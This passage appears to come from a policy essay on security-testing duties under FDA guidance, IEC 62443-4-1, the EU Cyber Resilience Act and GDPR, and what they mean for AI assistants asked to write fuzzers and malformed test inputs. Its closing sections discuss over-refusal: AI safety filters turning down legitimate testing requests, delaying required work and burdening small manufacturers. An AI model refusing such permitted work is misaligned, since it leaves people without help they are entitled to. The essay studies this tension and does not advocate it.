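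| IEC 62443-4-1, for industrial systems | Voluntary standard | Test external interfaces with malformed or unexpected inputs; fuzzing is an example |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding law, with most duties due to apply from 11 December 2027 | Carry out "effective and regular" security tests and reviews |
| Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Binding law | Regularly test the measures that protect personal data |

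The two texts that mention malformed inputs aren't binding by themselves. The three binding laws don't name a test method, so a manufacturer could in principle comply with all three without running a fuzzer.

The guidance and the standard have more influence than their legal status suggests. The FDA decides whether a device may be sold, and its guidance describes the evidence its reviewers expect. A manufacturer may use another approach but would have to convince the reviewers that it works equally well. The guidance also recommends further security testing after release, for example once a year. Its list of vulnerability tests refers to the section of IEC 62443-4-1 that calls for malformed inputs.

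A company that makes industrial controllers may have to follow IEC 62443-4-1 because a customer's contract requires it or because the company wants to be certified. The standard calls for tests on all external interfaces and protocols for which tools exist. As AI models make it easier to write a fuzzer for an obscure protocol, a manufacturer will find it harder to argue that no tool exists.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software sold in the EU, though not medical devices or cars, which have their own rules. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. Once the main duties apply, they will also have to keep reports of the tests they used to show that a product complies. Breaking the central requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Products that follow the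 EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply, so any test methods in those standards could become the usual way to show compliance.

The Act doesn't require a volunteer to test an image library that she gives away without making money from it. A company that sells a camera containing the library is covered, and must check the components it uses. The Act's introductory text lists extra security tests as one way to do so. If the company finds a vulnerability in the library, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has developed. The volunteer may therefore receive more inputs that crash the library.

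Britain has so far relied largely on voluntary codes for software companies. In its October 2026 budget, the government promised to consult next year on who should be liable for breaches caused by insecure technology (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). If software companies become liable, evidence of thorough testing could matter in court.

### Consequences for AI companies

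None of these texts mentions an AI assistant that writes test inputs. The tool offences apply to people and companies. The Budapest Convention requires its members to make a company liable for crimes that its leaders commit for its benefit, or that poor supervision makes possible.

An AI company that lets its assistant write harnesses and damaged images for the public is unlikely to be committing any of these offences, because it doesn't intend a crime and doesn't make the files primarily for one. Britain's test of belief poses the most risk, but a company can know that one user in 1,000 is an attacker without believing that a particular set of images is likely to be used in an attack.

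That could change if the user says they plan to crash a hospital's image viewer. If a company's classifier rates a request as probably malicious and its assistant answers anyway, a prosecutor could also argue that the company believed misuse was likely. A court would first have to decide whether the classifier's score counts as the company's belief. These risks give companies a legal reason to refuse requests with a stated harmful purpose, but not to refuse all requests for malformed inputs.

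The duties to test fall on manufacturers, so an AI company doesn't breach them by refusing to help. A manufacturer can instead use a free fuzzer, hire a testing firm or try another model. But a refusal can delay testing that a regulator expects, and it will probably hurt a small device maker more than a large one with its own security team.

The overlap between required tests and filtered requests is clearest for industrial systems. IEC 62443-4-1 calls for testing a controller's external interfaces with malformed messages. In July 2026, Anthropic listed abuse of industrial protocols as high-risk for Fable 5. A manufacturer following the standard could therefore ask for test inputs that the filter is meant to detect.

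An assistant shouldn't answer just because a prompt cites the standard, but the standard is useful evidence for the frequency rating in Irregular's framework. The FDA expects this kind of testing from device makers, and IEC 62443-4-1 calls for it from controller makers, so it can hardly count as rare.
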